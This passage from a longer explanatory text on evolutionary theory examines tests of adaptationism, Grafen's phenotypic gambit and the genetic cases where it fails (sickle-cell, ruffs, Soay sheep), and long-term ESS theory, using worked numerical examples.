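In the bee experiments, both hypotheses assumed that selection had led the bees to maximize some quantity. Orzack and Sober wanted to test that assumption too. They defined adaptationism as the view that selection sufficiently explains most traits above the molecular level, and that these traits are the best available in their populations. "Best available" excludes imaginary traits, such as an elephant's ability to escape predators by flying.

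They proposed to test it one trait at a time, using what they called a censored model, which includes selection but leaves out other evolutionary influences such as mutation and drift. A trait passes if the model's predictions are numerically accurate and fit every individual equally well, because adding the other influences could then not improve the predictions much.

A single result is weak evidence about nature in general, so Orzack and Sober asked for 40 or 50 such studies. If 45 out of 50 traits passed, they would accept adaptationism. They examined hundreds of published tests and found only two sets of studies with the right structure, the one on digger wasps and one on sex ratios in a parasitic wasp. In the sex-ratio studies, the models predicted most of the trends but not the numbers. Orzack and Sober hoped biologists might complete the project in about ten years.

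They also answered the charge that adaptationism is untestable. The rival view, pluralism, holds that several forces besides selection have been important in evolution. Stories about chance and constraint are as easy to invent as stories about advantage, so if the ease of inventing stories makes adaptationism untestable, pluralism is untestable too.

Brandon and Rausher (1996), in *Testing adaptationism*, took the project seriously but thought that both the hypothesis and the test were badly flawed. One problem is that the conclusion can depend on the period a model covers. In a population with three variants of a trait, the fittest might disappear by chance while it is still rare, after which selection spreads the second-best. A biologist who starts the analysis after the loss will find that selection explains everything, while one who starts before it will find that chance was essential.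 Brandon and Rausher proposed starting the analysis from when all the relevant variants existed.

They also argued that an optimality model is the wrong tool for testing whether selection alone produced a trait, because that is a different question from whether the trait is optimal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raised another problem with comparing a censored model to one that includes drift or constraints. The fuller model is more complex, and more complex models usually fit the data better whether or not they are closer to the truth.

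Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, noted that nobody had carried out the test in the 28 years since it was proposed, and doubted that anyone could. With Brandon and Rausher's starting point, a model of how laboratory bacteria came to feed on citrate would cover less than two decades, while a model of deep-sea vision in the coelacanth, a fish, would cover about 200 million years. Yet Orzack and Sober would count each as one success or failure. Biologists also have no agreed list of traits from which to draw a fair sample. If they used only traits they had already studied, the result might reflect their interests more than what is common in nature.

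These objections are strong against counting optimal traits across all of life but much weaker against testing one trait in one population. Brandon and Rausher themselves said that the value of studying adaptation does not depend on the outcome of the larger project.

### How to settle a particular case

A researcher studying honeybees would have to name the currency, and say how large an error would count against it, before seeing any loads. The energy used in carrying should then be measured independently of the loads it is supposed to explain. Pierce and Ollason doubted that such independence is possible, but a physiologist can measure how much energy a loaded bee uses without knowing how many flowers it will choose to visit. It is harder to establish what the bee perceives, and the critics have a stronger point there. Edward Allen Herre, Carlos Machado and Stuart West reached a similar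 conclusion about fig wasps, whose sex ratios usually follow the predicted trend but seldom match the predicted numbers. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptationism and Optimality*, they argued that such results are hard to interpret until someone also tests the model's assumptions.

The experiment also needs rival hypotheses that predict different loads. Delivery rate and efficiency both concern energy, but Núñez suggested that bees return early to exchange information with other workers, since a bee that stays away too long may miss news of a better source. At least one rival should explain the load without appealing to any advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes biologists for still publishing claims of optimality without naming any alternative.

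If the favored model fails, the researcher can revise it but then has to test the new version on different bees. If several revisions in a row fit the data from the old bees but fail on the new ones, while a model that assumes no advantage predicts both, biologists would have good reason to give up the claim that crop loads are optimal, even though someone could always propose another currency.

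## The phenotypic gambit and the geneticists' objection

Even an experimenter who named the currency in advance and measured the honeybees' energy use separately would still be assuming that, if bees that carry the best load leave the most gene copies, the hive will come to consist of such bees. Whether it does depends on how bees inherit their loading behavior, which the model leaves out.

### What the gambit assumes

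Alan Grafen gave this assumption its name in 1984, in a chapter for the second edition of Krebs and Davies's *Behavioural Ecology*. A modeler who makes the phenotypic gambit assumes the following:

- A single gene determines the strategy, and each individual is haploid, meaning that it carries only one copy.
- Each strategy has its own allele, so offspring always have the same strategy as their parent.
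- The payoff in the model is the number of offspring that a carrier of the allele leaves.
- Mutation is frequent enough to give every strategy a chance to invade.

Osinga and Marshall, who model traits that depend on several genes, put this definition at one extreme of the choices open to a modeler.

Under these assumptions, evolution is easy to predict. Suppose that carriers of a new allele leave 5 percent more offspring than everyone else. The ratio of new alleles to old ones then grows by 5 percent each generation. An allele that starts in one in a thousand individuals will be in the majority after about 140 generations, and it will keep spreading until the whole population carries it.

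The assumptions are false for nearly every animal that behavioral ecologists study. Crows and dung flies have two copies of most genes, their offspring are not copies of either parent, and many genes probably affect how high a crow flies with a mussel. Grafen knew this, which is why he called the step a gambit, after the chess openings in which a player gives up a pawn in the hope of a better position. The biologist gives up realistic genetics and hopes to predict the right behavior anyway.

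The anthropologist Eric Alden Smith (2002), in *Three Styles in the Evolutionary Analysis of Human Behavior*, called the phenotypic gambit a calculated risk. He used the term more broadly, to cover ignoring cultural inheritance, a species' ancestry and how individuals make decisions. Some biologists treat ignoring how individuals make decisions as a separate assumption, called the behavioral gambit.

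### Why Grafen thought the bet worth making

Biologists make the phenotypic gambit partly because they seldom know which genes affect a wild animal's behavior. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) point out that a field biologist who makes the gambit needs to know only how a behavior affects the number of offspring and how closely the affected animals are related. The biologist can then apply the same model to many species and compare them.

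The gambit may also succeed because real genetics is so complicated. Springer, Crespi and Swanson (2011), in *Beyond the phenotypic gambit*, follow Grafen in suggesting that when many genes each have a small effect, no single gene can make the prediction much less accurate. Suppose that a hundred genes each change a honeybee's load by a fraction of a flower. If one of them is unusual, for instance because its heterozygotes do best, the load will be off by only a fraction of a flower, and selection can still reach almost any load by changing allele frequencies at the other 99.

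The different genes in an animal also tend to benefit from the same traits. If an allele gained at the expense of the animal's other genes, selection would favor any gene that suppressed it. Levin and Grafen use this to explain why biologists can usually treat the individual as a single unit with one goal.

Geneticists accept that this often works, but they can describe ordinary genetic systems in which it does not.

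### When the best genotype cannot take over

The simplest such system has one gene with two alleles. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell allele are partly protected against it, while people with two copies have sickle-cell disease. As an illustration, fitness might be 0.9 for people with no copy, 1 for people with one copy, and 0.2 for people with two.

Let q be the frequency of the sickle-cell allele. If people mate at random, a normal allele finds itself paired with another normal allele with probability 1 − q and with a sickle-cell allele with probability q. The average fitness of its carriers is therefore

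0.9(1 − q) + q,

and the average for carriers of a sickle-cell allele is

(1 − q) + 0.2q.

While the sickle-cell allele is rare, nearly all its carriers are heterozygotes, and it spreads. As it becomes more common, more of its carriers have two copies. The two alleles have equal average fitness when q = 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and their frequencies then stop changing.

| Copies of the sickle-cell allele | Fitness | Share of newborns at equilibrium |
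|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 79% |
| One | 1 | 20% |
| Two | 0.2 | 1% |

Only about 20 percent of newborns have the best genotype, and selection cannot raise that share for long because heterozygotes also have homozygous children. A modeler using the gambit would treat the protected phenotype as a strategy that breeds true and would predict that everyone has it. Springer and colleagues credit Grafen himself with the point that no haploid model can reproduce this case.

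### When selection lowers average fitness

The average fitness in the sickle-cell example is about 0.91, the highest that a randomly mating population with these two alleles can reach. As Birch explains in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, average fitness reliably rises in models of this kind, with one gene, random mating and fitnesses that do not depend on how common each type is. Biologists often picture such a population as climbing a hill whose height is average fitness.

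In 1964 the statistician Patrick Moran showed that selection does not always increase average fitness when fitness depends on two genes. In his model, selection lowers average fitness, and the population settles far from any fitness peak.

A simpler example, which is not Moran's, shows how average fitness can fall. Suppose that one gene determines whether a bird has a thick or thin beak, and another determines whether it prefers hard or soft seeds. For simplicity, let each bird carry one copy of each gene. Thick-beaked birds that eat hard seeds have a fitness of 1, thin-beaked birds that eat soft seeds have 0.9, and mismatched birds have 0.5. At first the population contains equal numbers of the two matched types and no mismatched birds, so average fitness is 0.95.

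The thick-beaked birds leave more offspring, so both their alleles rise in frequency from 50 to about 53 percent. But about half of all matings are between the two types, and half of the chicks from those matings get their beak from one parent and their taste from the other. A quarter of the next generation is therefore mismatched, and average fitness falls to about 0.84.

In this example, selection favored the more successful alleles, but fitness still fell. Birch's explanation is that selection depends on how well an allele's current carriers do, while the fitness of their offspring also depends on which other genes the allele ends up with. The drop in fitness is temporary here because the thick-beaked birds that eat hard seeds eventually take over, but in Moran's model the population never recovers.

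It is less clear how much this matters for the gambit, which concerns the best option for an individual, not the average of a population. In the earlier contest between fighters and yielders, an ESS model predicts that the population will settle at half the average payoff it would have if every bird yielded. Grafen, in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999), cited Moran and accepted that there may be no hill for gene frequencies to climb, but he defended the claim that individuals end up behaving as if they were maximizing something.

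That defense does not apply to the mismatched birds, which are not doing the best they could as individuals either. Because of Moran's result, biologists have no general theorem that selection raises fitness, so the gambit needs empirical support. Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, describe it as an empirical bet that genetic systems that obstruct optimization are fairly rare, or that selection will eventually overcome them. They note that interactions between genes are common, so nobody can assume in advance that the bet is safe. They find it plausible that the success of optimality models shows such interactions seldom matter much, but that would justify the gambit by the models' record rather than by mathematics.

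### When one gene affects two traits

Pleiotropy causes a different problem. If the same genes affect two traits, selection on one of them also changes the other. Russell Lande published the standard equation for this in 1979:

change in traits = G × β

Here β lists the strength of selection on each trait, that is, how steeply fitness rises with that trait when the other stays the same. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances. A trait's variance measures how much individuals differ in it because of genes that they can pass on. The covariance measures how far the inherited differences in one trait go together with those in the other. For two traits, the equation becomes

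change in trait 1 = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂
change in trait 2 = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Suppose, for example, that male bluebirds gain by attacking rivals and lose by attacking their mates. Selection on the first kind of aggression is 1 and on the second −0.5. Both variances are 1. If different genes affected the two kinds of aggression, the covariance would be 0, and in one generation attacks on rivals would rise by 1 and attacks on mates would fall by 0.5. If the covariance is 0.8 instead, the changes are

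rivals: 1 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.6
mates: 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.3

Males become more aggressive toward their mates even though selection opposes this aggression. A biologist who studied only that behavior would be tempted to look for its advantage, the habit Gould and Lewontin criticized. Springer and colleagues say that optimality methods alone cannot distinguish an adaptation from a by-product of selection on something else.

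However, the equation describes one generation of change, while an optimality model predicts the endpoint. With a covariance of 0.8, some males still inherit a tendency to attack rivals but not their mates, and selection may be able to make that tendency more common over enough generations. If the covariance were 1, there would be no such males, and both kinds of aggression would rise by 0.5.

### Do visible correlations reveal genetic ones?

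To use Lande's equation, a biologist needs the genetic covariances, which requires records of who is related to whom. It is much easier to measure whether bold animals also tend to be aggressive. Many researchers therefore assume that the observed correlation between two traits resembles the genetic one. They also call this the phenotypic gambit, although it is a different assumption from the one Grafen described.

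The two correlations can differ because animals also resemble each other for reasons they did not inherit. Heritability, written h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from inherited differences. If two traits have the same heritability, then

visible correlation = h² × genetic correlation + (1 − h²) × environmental correlation.

Suppose that genes for longer legs also make a chick's feathers duller, with a genetic correlation of −0.4, but that well-fed chicks have both longer legs and brighter feathers, with an environmental correlation of 0.4. If the heritability of both traits is 0.8, the phenotypic correlation is −0.24, which has the same sign as the genetic correlation. If it is 0.25, the phenotypic correlation is +0.2, and a researcher who relies on it will get the sign of the genetic correlation wrong.

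Hadfield, Nutall and colleagues (2007), in *Testing the phenotypic gambit*, found this pattern in wild blue tits. They moved chicks between nests to separate the effects of a chick's parents from those of the nest it grew up in, and measured four color traits and two skeletal ones. The color traits had little heritable variation and depended noticeably on the shared nest, while the skeletal traits had more heritable variation and depended less on the nest. Growing up in the same nest produced positive correlations between all the traits, which hid negative genetic correlations between some of the color and skeletal traits. Hadfield and colleagues concluded that researchers could not rely on the gambit for these traits, and urged caution about using it for behavior as well.

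Tests on behavior have given the gambit more support. For *Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird*, Brommer and Kluen (2012) swapped blue tit chicks between nests in Finland over three years and tested 2,896 of them. When the oldest chicks in a nest were 16 days old, the researchers held each chick on its back and counted its struggles, timed 30 breaths, and scored how much it fought while they measured it. Heritabilities were only 16 to 29 percent, so the nest and other circumstances could easily have made the phenotypic correlations misleading. They still described the genetic correlations reasonably well, although for one pair of traits the phenotypic correlation was significantly weaker than the genetic one.

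This agrees with a 2011 review by Ned Dochtermann. According to Brommer and Kluen, it covered 13 species, mostly domestic or laboratory animals, and found that visible correlations in behavior usually had the same sign as the genetic ones but not necessarily the same size. A more recent comparison, *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations* (2024), reports that the two kinds of correlation were correlated at 0.73. Visible correlations thus accounted for only about half of the variation in the genetic ones, though they mostly had the same sign.

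In 2026, *Age-related changes and selective disappearance shape variation in bold-shy continuum in guppies* reported that boldness and survival were correlated both phenotypically and genetically, and that the genetic correlation was apparently stronger. The guppies lived in a laboratory, where conditions vary less than in a stream, so environmental differences were less likely to hide the genetic pattern.

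These studies matter to optimality modelers because a model's constraints often include a trade-off, such as the survival a bird gives up by raising more young. If well-fed birds both raise more young and survive better, a modeler who only watches birds may miss the trade-off and then predict the wrong number of young. Researchers can avoid this error by changing the number of young experimentally. None of these studies tested whether an animal's behavior is at its optimum.

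### Strategies that depend on a few genes

If Grafen's gambit works because many small genetic effects average out, it should be least reliable where one or two genes control a trait. Springer and colleagues recommend studying such traits for that reason. Some of their examples are behaviors of things without brains, such as sperm. Opossum and silverfish sperm swim faster in pairs, but only one sperm can fertilize the egg, so the partners have to separate at some point. Biologists can model when they separate in the same way they model animals that cooperate and compete. But these interactions may depend on a few proteins, and if one of them is inherited in an unusual way, the outcome could change.

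The ruff, a wading bird, shows that a few genes can also control complicated behavior in an animal with a brain. Male ruffs gather at display grounds in spring. Most are "independents", which usually have dark plumes and defend small courts. "Satellites" are usually paler and display beside the independents without defending a court. A few males, called "faeders", look like females and mate by stealth. Each male stays the same type for life.

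In 2016 two teams of geneticists traced these types to one stretch of chromosome, about a hundred genes long, that had flipped end to end millions of years ago. Chromosome pairs normally exchange segments when eggs and sperm form, but a flipped stretch rarely exchanges anything with an ordinary one, so its genes pass to the offspring as a block. Independents have two ordinary copies. Satellites and faeders each have one ordinary copy and one flipped copy, but the flipped copy differs between the two types. In 2025 Jasmine Loveland and colleagues linked the low testosterone of satellites and faeders to a single gene in the flipped block that makes an enzyme that breaks testosterone down.

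A ruff that would do better with a satellite's courtship and an independent's hormones therefore has little chance of inheriting both. The flip also broke an essential gene, so embryos with two flipped copies die. In the simplest ESS model, each strategy breeds true, and all the strategies that persist are equally successful. But if a tenth of living ruffs carry a flipped copy, those birds must parent about 6 percent more fertilized eggs than the others, averaged over both sexes, to replace the copies lost in dead embryos. An ESS model can still help explain why several types of male coexist, but its prediction of their relative success will be wrong.

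In 2008, Jake Gratten and colleagues reported an even plainer example in the wild Soay sheep of St Kilda, off Scotland. Dark sheep are larger than light ones, and larger sheep tend to have higher fitness, yet dark sheep had become rarer. The dark allele sits close to other genetic variants that affect size and fitness. As a result, sheep with two dark alleles are large but have lower fitness than sheep with one, although both are equally dark. A model based only on appearance cannot distinguish the two genotypes.

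*Recombinant inbred systems can advance research in behavioral ecology* (2012) cites work by Gratten's team and by Hadfield's as cases where the gambit's predictions were wrong, but it grants that biologists can study the costs and benefits of a behavior without genetics if they only want to know its adaptive value.

### Good and bad uses of the gambit

A modeler can also misuse the gambit in ways that have nothing to do with genes. Eriksson, Strimling and Cownden (2017) compared successful applications of the gambit with an influential group of models of human cooperation. In the successful applications, the modeler assumes that one allele controls a behavior, then works out how that behavior affects fitness from the animal's life history and surroundings. Parker's dung fly model fits this description because its numbers came from measurements.

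The cooperation models start with costs and benefits to fitness and leave the behavior itself unspecified. Suppose helping costs the helper 1 unit and gives the partner 3, and two individuals meet ten times. If both help at first and then copy the other's last move, each ends up with 20 units. An individual that never helps gets only 3 from such a partner. Reciprocity therefore does well, but only because the modeler chose those numbers. Eriksson and colleagues call this a closed theoretical loop. Such a model cannot predict when people will cooperate or explain how cooperation began, because nothing in it comes from observation.

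*On our best behavior* (2009) argued that the gambit worsens problems that optimality models of human behavior already have. People learn much of their behavior from one another, which adds a second kind of inheritance that the modeler has to ignore. The criticism is fair when applied to models meant to explain human cooperation, but it is less damaging to models used only to test whether reciprocity could be stable under stated conditions.

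### Which traits are most at risk

Springer and colleagues expect problems with traits that depend on one or two genes, while the guppy study warns about traits with low heritability that depend on many. These warnings are compatible because they concern different assumptions. When many genes each affect a behavior weakly, selection has more ways to bring it to its optimum, but biologists have more difficulty inferring its genetic correlations from the phenotype.

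The phenotypic gambit is riskiest for predicting what an animal does when a trait comes in a few distinct, lifelong forms, like the ruff's. It is next riskiest when a trait shares most of its genes with another trait under stronger selection. The gambit looks safer for the load a bee carries and the height from which a crow drops a mussel. Both vary continuously, and the animals adjust them to circumstances, so selection does not need a separate allele for each load or height.

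Biologists can often identify the traits for which the gambit is riskiest without sequencing DNA. If one gene controls a strategy, the offspring fall into distinct types in regular proportions. David Lank and colleagues bred ruffs in captivity and reported in 1995 that the proportions of independents and satellites among the birds' sons fit control by a single gene, two decades before anyone found the flipped section of chromosome.

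## Whether genetic detail washes out in the long run

In the sickle-cell example, the population cannot consist entirely of people with the best phenotype because only two alleles are available. But mutation keeps supplying new alleles, and one of them might eventually give the same protection in a form that breeds true. The main theoretical defense of the phenotypic gambit relies on this possibility, which would make genetic obstacles temporary.

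The defense began with Ilan Eshel, an Israeli mathematician whose early results had counted against the gambit. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (2023), a history that Parker co-wrote, recounts that Eshel visited Lewontin's laboratory at Harvard in 1975–76 and found that ESSs rarely matched the stable states of genetic models. Lewontin later criticized ESS models in print. Eshel came to think that the two kinds of model describe different time scales, and he worked out the theory with the geneticist Marcus Feldman in a 1984 paper.

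### Two time scales and two kinds of stability

*Optimality and Evolutionary Stability under Short-Term and Long-Term Selection* (Eshel and Feldman 2001) defines short-term evolution as change in the frequencies of a fixed set of genotypes, usually those already in the population. In long-term evolution, new mutations keep arriving. Most disappear, but now and then one spreads, and the population settles at a new equilibrium until the next successful mutation. Bergman, Eshel and Feldman (1997) classified most of population genetics as the study of short-term evolution and used long-term evolution to connect population genetics with ESS models.

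An equilibrium is internally stable if the population returns to it after a small change in the frequencies of the alleles it already has. It is externally stable if it also resists invasion by new alleles. The sickle-cell equilibrium is internally stable, because if the sickle-cell allele rises above 11 percent by chance, it does worse than average and falls back. But the equilibrium need not be externally stable. Van Cleve (2023) explains this with a similar case in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*.

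Suppose that a mutation produces an allele T that gives a fitness of 1 in every combination, whether the other copy is normal, sickle-cell or another T. The population's average fitness is 0.91, so at first T multiplies each generation by

1 / 0.911 ≈ 1.10.

At 10 percent growth per generation, T would go from one in 10,000 copies of the gene to one in 100 in about 50 generations. T keeps spreading because no genotype does better than its carriers, and eventually everyone has two copies. The whole population then has the best phenotype, as a modeler using the gambit would have predicted.

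The last part of this process is slow. Once T is common, a normal allele lowers fitness only when it is paired with another normal allele, which is rare. Selection takes about 900 generations to reduce the normal allele from 10 percent to 1 percent, which in humans is more than 20,000 years.

T is imaginary, but there is a real third allele, called C, in West Africa. Estimates that Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Walter Bodmer published in 1971 gave people with two copies of C a fitness of about 1.3 on the scale used here, higher than anyone else's. One copy of C gave about 0.9 next to a normal allele and 0.7 next to a sickle-cell allele. While C is rare, nearly all its carriers have only one copy, so their average fitness is

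0.9 × 0.89 + 0.7 × 0.11 ≈ 0.88.

This is below 0.91, so C would die out even though a population in which everyone had two copies would be much better off. In 2001, however, David Modiano and colleagues reported from Burkina Faso that one copy of C reduced the risk of clinical malaria by 29 percent and two copies by 93 percent. With partial protection from a single copy, C may spread, and Modiano's team expected it to replace the sickle-cell allele in that region if malaria remained uncontrolled. The long-term outcome therefore depends on what one copy of C does, which is the kind of detail the gambit leaves out.

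### The streetcar

In 1996 the theoretical biologist Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before reaching a final one. The temporary stops are internally stable equilibria, and their locations depend on which alleles exist and how they combine. A successful mutation sets the streetcar moving again. It reaches the final stop when no new allele can invade, and selection on phenotypes determines where that stop is.

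Genetics matters so much less at the last stop because a rare allele has almost no effect on the population around it. Its fate depends on how well its carriers do among individuals that behave as before. Let I be the population's average strategy and J the average strategy of the new allele's carriers. In the notation of the ESS conditions, Van Cleve gives the allele's growth per generation as

E(J, I) / E(I, I).

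Biologists call this ratio invasion fitness. If it is below 1, then E(I, I) > E(J, I), which is the first of the two conditions for an ESS. When two genes affect the behavior, the new allele occurs alongside various alleles of the second gene, and J is an average over those combinations. The allele still invades only if J does better than I.

In the earlier contest between fighters and yielders, the ESS was to fight half the time. Suppose the available alleles can only produce a population that fights in 40 percent of contests. If fitness depends only on the payoffs, the average individual gets 0.68. Carriers of a new allele that fight half the time get 0.70, so the allele becomes about 3 percent more common per generation and moves the population toward the ESS, where no new allele has an advantage.

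Hammerstein and the economist Reinhard Selten derived two general results. First, a population can be stable in the long term only if its strategy is a Nash strategy, meaning that no alternative does better against it. Second, if all individuals have the same phenotype, the population is stable in the long term exactly when that phenotype is an ESS. Franz Weissing, another theoretical biologist, showed in 1996 that these results also hold for many genes, for quite general mating systems and for payoffs that vary nonlinearly with behavior.

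### How long the stops last

The argument requires mutations to be rare enough that each one spreads or disappears before the next arrives. It also requires enough different alleles to get around every obstacle, and an environment that stays the same in the meantime. These requirements conflict, because the rarer useful mutations are, the longer the environment has to stay the same.

A long-running experiment with bacteria suggests how long a new adaptation can take to evolve. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* in flasks that also contained citrate, which the bacteria could not eat in the presence of oxygen. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations evolved the ability to do so. Then one did, after earlier mutations had made the decisive one more likely to occur or more useful. The bacteria reproduce without sex, so they did not face the obstacles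 in the sickle-cell case, and their populations were far larger than those of most birds. A bird that breeds once a year would need more than 30,000 years to go through as many generations, and its environment would have changed greatly since the last ice age. Because of this evolutionary lag, an allele that would once have been optimal might no longer be so when it finally arose.

New obstacles can also appear as old ones disappear. *Elastic, not plastic species* (2010) illustrates this with a species in which sexual selection favors large bodies, which have trouble losing heat. Alleles that aid cooling spread even if they have harmful side effects. When a cooling allele without side effects arises, bodies can become larger still, which makes more of the harmful cooling alleles beneficial on balance. The paper proposes that populations usually stay at a stop until a new species forms. This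 is a minority view, and the paper concedes that nobody knows whether obstacles accumulate faster than mutations remove them.

Some populations never settle into a stable state. Maynard Smith and Hofbauer (1986), in *The "Battle of the Sexes"*, analyzed a game from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* in which females either insist on a long courtship or do not, and males either help to raise the young or leave. When most females insist on courtship, helpful males do best. Once most males are helpful, females can save time by skipping the courtship, which gives an advantage to males that leave, and then to females that insist. In a model with two genes, the population ends up cycling through these stages forever, so a biologist who observed it at one moment would see behavior that was about to change.

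### When heterozygotes ask for half

The philosopher Hannah Rubin argued in 2016 that the gambit can fail even in the long term. One of Rubin's cases is the Nash demand game, in which two individuals divide a resource. Each demands a share. If the demands add up to no more than the whole, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. With three possible demands, the payoffs are:

| Own demand | Other demands 1/3 | Other demands 1/2 | Other demands 2/3 |
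|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

If offspring are clones of their parents, the population settles in one of two states, depending on where it starts. Either everyone demands half, or half of the population demands a third and the rest demands two-thirds. In the mixed state, both types average a third, while a rare individual that demands half averages only a quarter. An ESS model predicts the same two outcomes.

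Now suppose that one gene with two alleles, L and H, controls the demand. Individuals with two copies of L demand a third, those with two copies of H demand two-thirds, and heterozygotes demand half. Let p be the frequency of L. With random mating, a share (1 − p)² of the population demands two-thirds, so the average payoff from demanding half is

W = ½ [1 − (1 − p)²].

The two alleles then have these average payoffs:

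L: p/3 + (1 − p)W
H: pW + (1 − p)(2/3)p²

They are equal when p is about 0.63. Below that value L spreads, and above it H spreads, so the population settles there.

| Demand | Genotype | Share at equilibrium | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | LL | 39.7% | 0.33 |
| 1/2 | LH | 46.6% | 0.43 |
| 2/3 | HH | 13.7% | 0.26 |

This equilibrium is neither of the two states that the ESS model predicts. These alleles can produce both states, but neither lasts beyond one generation. If everyone is a heterozygote and demands half, a quarter of the next generation demands a third and another quarter demands two-thirds. If the population starts with equal numbers of LL and HH individuals, random mating produces the same proportions. From either starting point, the population then moves to the equilibrium in the table.

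Eshel's answer would be to wait for a third allele. If a new allele made its carriers demand half, whatever their other allele, they would earn 0.43 when the average is 0.37. The allele would grow by about 17 percent per generation and eventually bring the population to an even split. But suppose the new allele is recessive, so that only individuals with two copies demand half. Those with one copy demand a third if their other allele is L and two-thirds if it is H. While the allele is rare, its carriers earn only about 0.31, and it disappears. If everyone already had two copies, however, neither L nor H could invade. The even split would be an ESS, but the population cannot reach it by way of this allele.

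The theorems do not rule this out, because they assume that an allele that can invade will arise. Rubin's example therefore challenges that assumption more than the mathematics. A modeler who doesn't know the genetics cannot tell whether such an allele is likely to arise.

An ESS can also be unreachable for reasons unrelated to heterozygotes. Suppose male frogs do best by calling 50% louder than their neighbors. If all the males are silent, a male does best to stay silent too, so silence is an ESS. But if the males call even faintly, slightly louder males have an advantage, and the population moves away from silence. Biologists call such an ESS a Garden of Eden, because no population outside it can evolve into it. Huttegger and Zollman argue more generally, in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, that showing a state is uninvadable does not show that a population is likely to evolve there.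 Modelers now usually check separately that nearby populations would evolve toward the ESS, a property called convergence stability.

### Where the theory stands

Van Cleve restates the central result for large, randomly mating populations in which two genes affect the choice between two behaviors. Every externally stable equilibrium produces an ESS, and every internally stable equilibrium that produces an ESS is also externally stable. Other work probably extends this result to any finite number of genes.

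The proof also assumes that mutations are rare, chance plays no part, individuals meet in random pairs, and payoffs change linearly with behavior. Van Cleve thinks modelers can relax some of these assumptions fairly easily, including the absence of chance. The restriction to two behaviors is more serious. With three, as in rock-paper-scissors, the ESS can be an internally unstable equilibrium, and a population at the ESS then moves away from it. The Nash demand game also has three behaviors.

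Invasion fitness has turned out to be more useful than the original theorem. Biologists can calculate it for populations with complicated genetics or family groups, and find the strategies that no rare allele can invade. But those strategies often depend on the genetics. For example, in an environment that switches between two states every 50 generations, a mutation rate of about 1 in 50 can be an ESS if the gene that controls the mutation rate always passes to offspring together with the gene that mutates. If the two genes often separate, an allele that raises the mutation rate benefits less from the useful mutations it causes. The stable rate falls as they separate more often, and reaches zero once they separate often enough.

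Van Cleve concludes that an ESS can be fairly independent of genetics in the simple case, but that many traits are not simple. Two traits that share genes may be enough to make genetics matter in the long run. The long-run defense of the gambit is therefore weaker than the streetcar image suggests. It applies best to a single behavior in a large, well-mixed population, and less well to traits that evolve together or to behavior among relatives.

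### How to recognize a last stop

Even where the theorem applies, it does not show that any particular population has reached the outcome it predicts, as Eshel admitted, according to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*. The population may not have had enough time, or it may have lost a useful allele by chance.

A trait's lack of change is poor evidence that it has reached its optimum. *Phenotypic stasis with genetic divergence* (2023) notes that traits usually show no directional change over periods of up to a million years, and that wild populations often fail to change even when a trait is heritable and under selection. A population that genetics is temporarily holding away from the optimum looks just as constant as one that has reached it. The ruff's chromosomal inversion has existed for millions of years, yet embryos with two copies still die because it breaks a gene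 they need. An inverted copy with a working version of that gene should spread, but apparently none has.

A better test is to create the phenotypes that a mutation might produce and measure their fitness. At the last stop, every alternative should have lower fitness, or at least no advantage while it is rare. Rohwer's work on Harris's sparrows came close to this test. Dye and testosterone together raised a pale bird's status, so an allele that darkened plumage and raised testosterone might be able to invade. But testosterone might reduce the birds' fitness more than higher status increases it, so a biologist would have to follow them through the winter and the next breeding season.

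Breeding records can show that a population has not reached the phenotypic optimum. If the fittest individuals regularly produce less fit offspring of other types, as in the sickle-cell case, some new allele could in principle do better. Finding that the fittest individuals breed true is weaker evidence that the population has reached the optimum, because a phenotype can breed true without being the best possible.

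Biologists can also compare populations that live in similar conditions but have different alleles. Temporary stops depend on genetic history, so populations at them should often behave differently. If several such populations have independently evolved the same behavior, genetic detail has probably washed out. Differences are harder to interpret, because some games, such as the Nash demand game, have more than one ESS, and populations may have reached different ones.

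Hammerstein and Susan Riechert compared two populations of a desert spider, *Agelenopsis aperta*, one in dry grassland and one in a richer habitat beside a stream. Contests between the grassland spiders closely matched the predictions of an ESS model, but those between the streamside spiders did not. Hammerstein and Riechert suggested that spiders arriving from elsewhere kept bringing in alleles that suited other conditions. Later work showed that the two populations differ genetically and that many alleles enter the streamside population from outside. That population may therefore not reach its ESS while immigrants keep arriving, even if it already has every allele it needs.

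## The objection that animals follow rules, not optima

Even in a population that has reached its final evolutionary equilibrium, animals may sometimes behave suboptimally. An animal inherits a nervous system that uses rules to turn a few cues into actions, rather than a separate response to every situation it will meet. Selection favors rules that do well on average across those situations, but even the best rule on average may do poorly in a particular case.

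The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described an example in the nineteenth century. A digger wasp that has caught a cricket leaves it at the entrance of her burrow, goes inside to inspect, and then comes out to fetch it. Fabre moved the cricket a little way off while the wasp was inside. He did this forty times, and each time she dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. Later writers made this wasp a symbol of mindless behavior, usually without mentioning that wasps in another colony soon stopped inspecting and dragged the cricket straight in. In nature, the inspection takes only a few seconds and no experimenter moves the cricket.

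### The behavioral gambit

Examples like this call into question the assumption that learning and other psychological mechanisms do not prevent an animal from behaving optimally. Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013) named this assumption the behavioral gambit in *Exposing the behavioral gambit*. The phenotypic gambit, by contrast, concerns genes.

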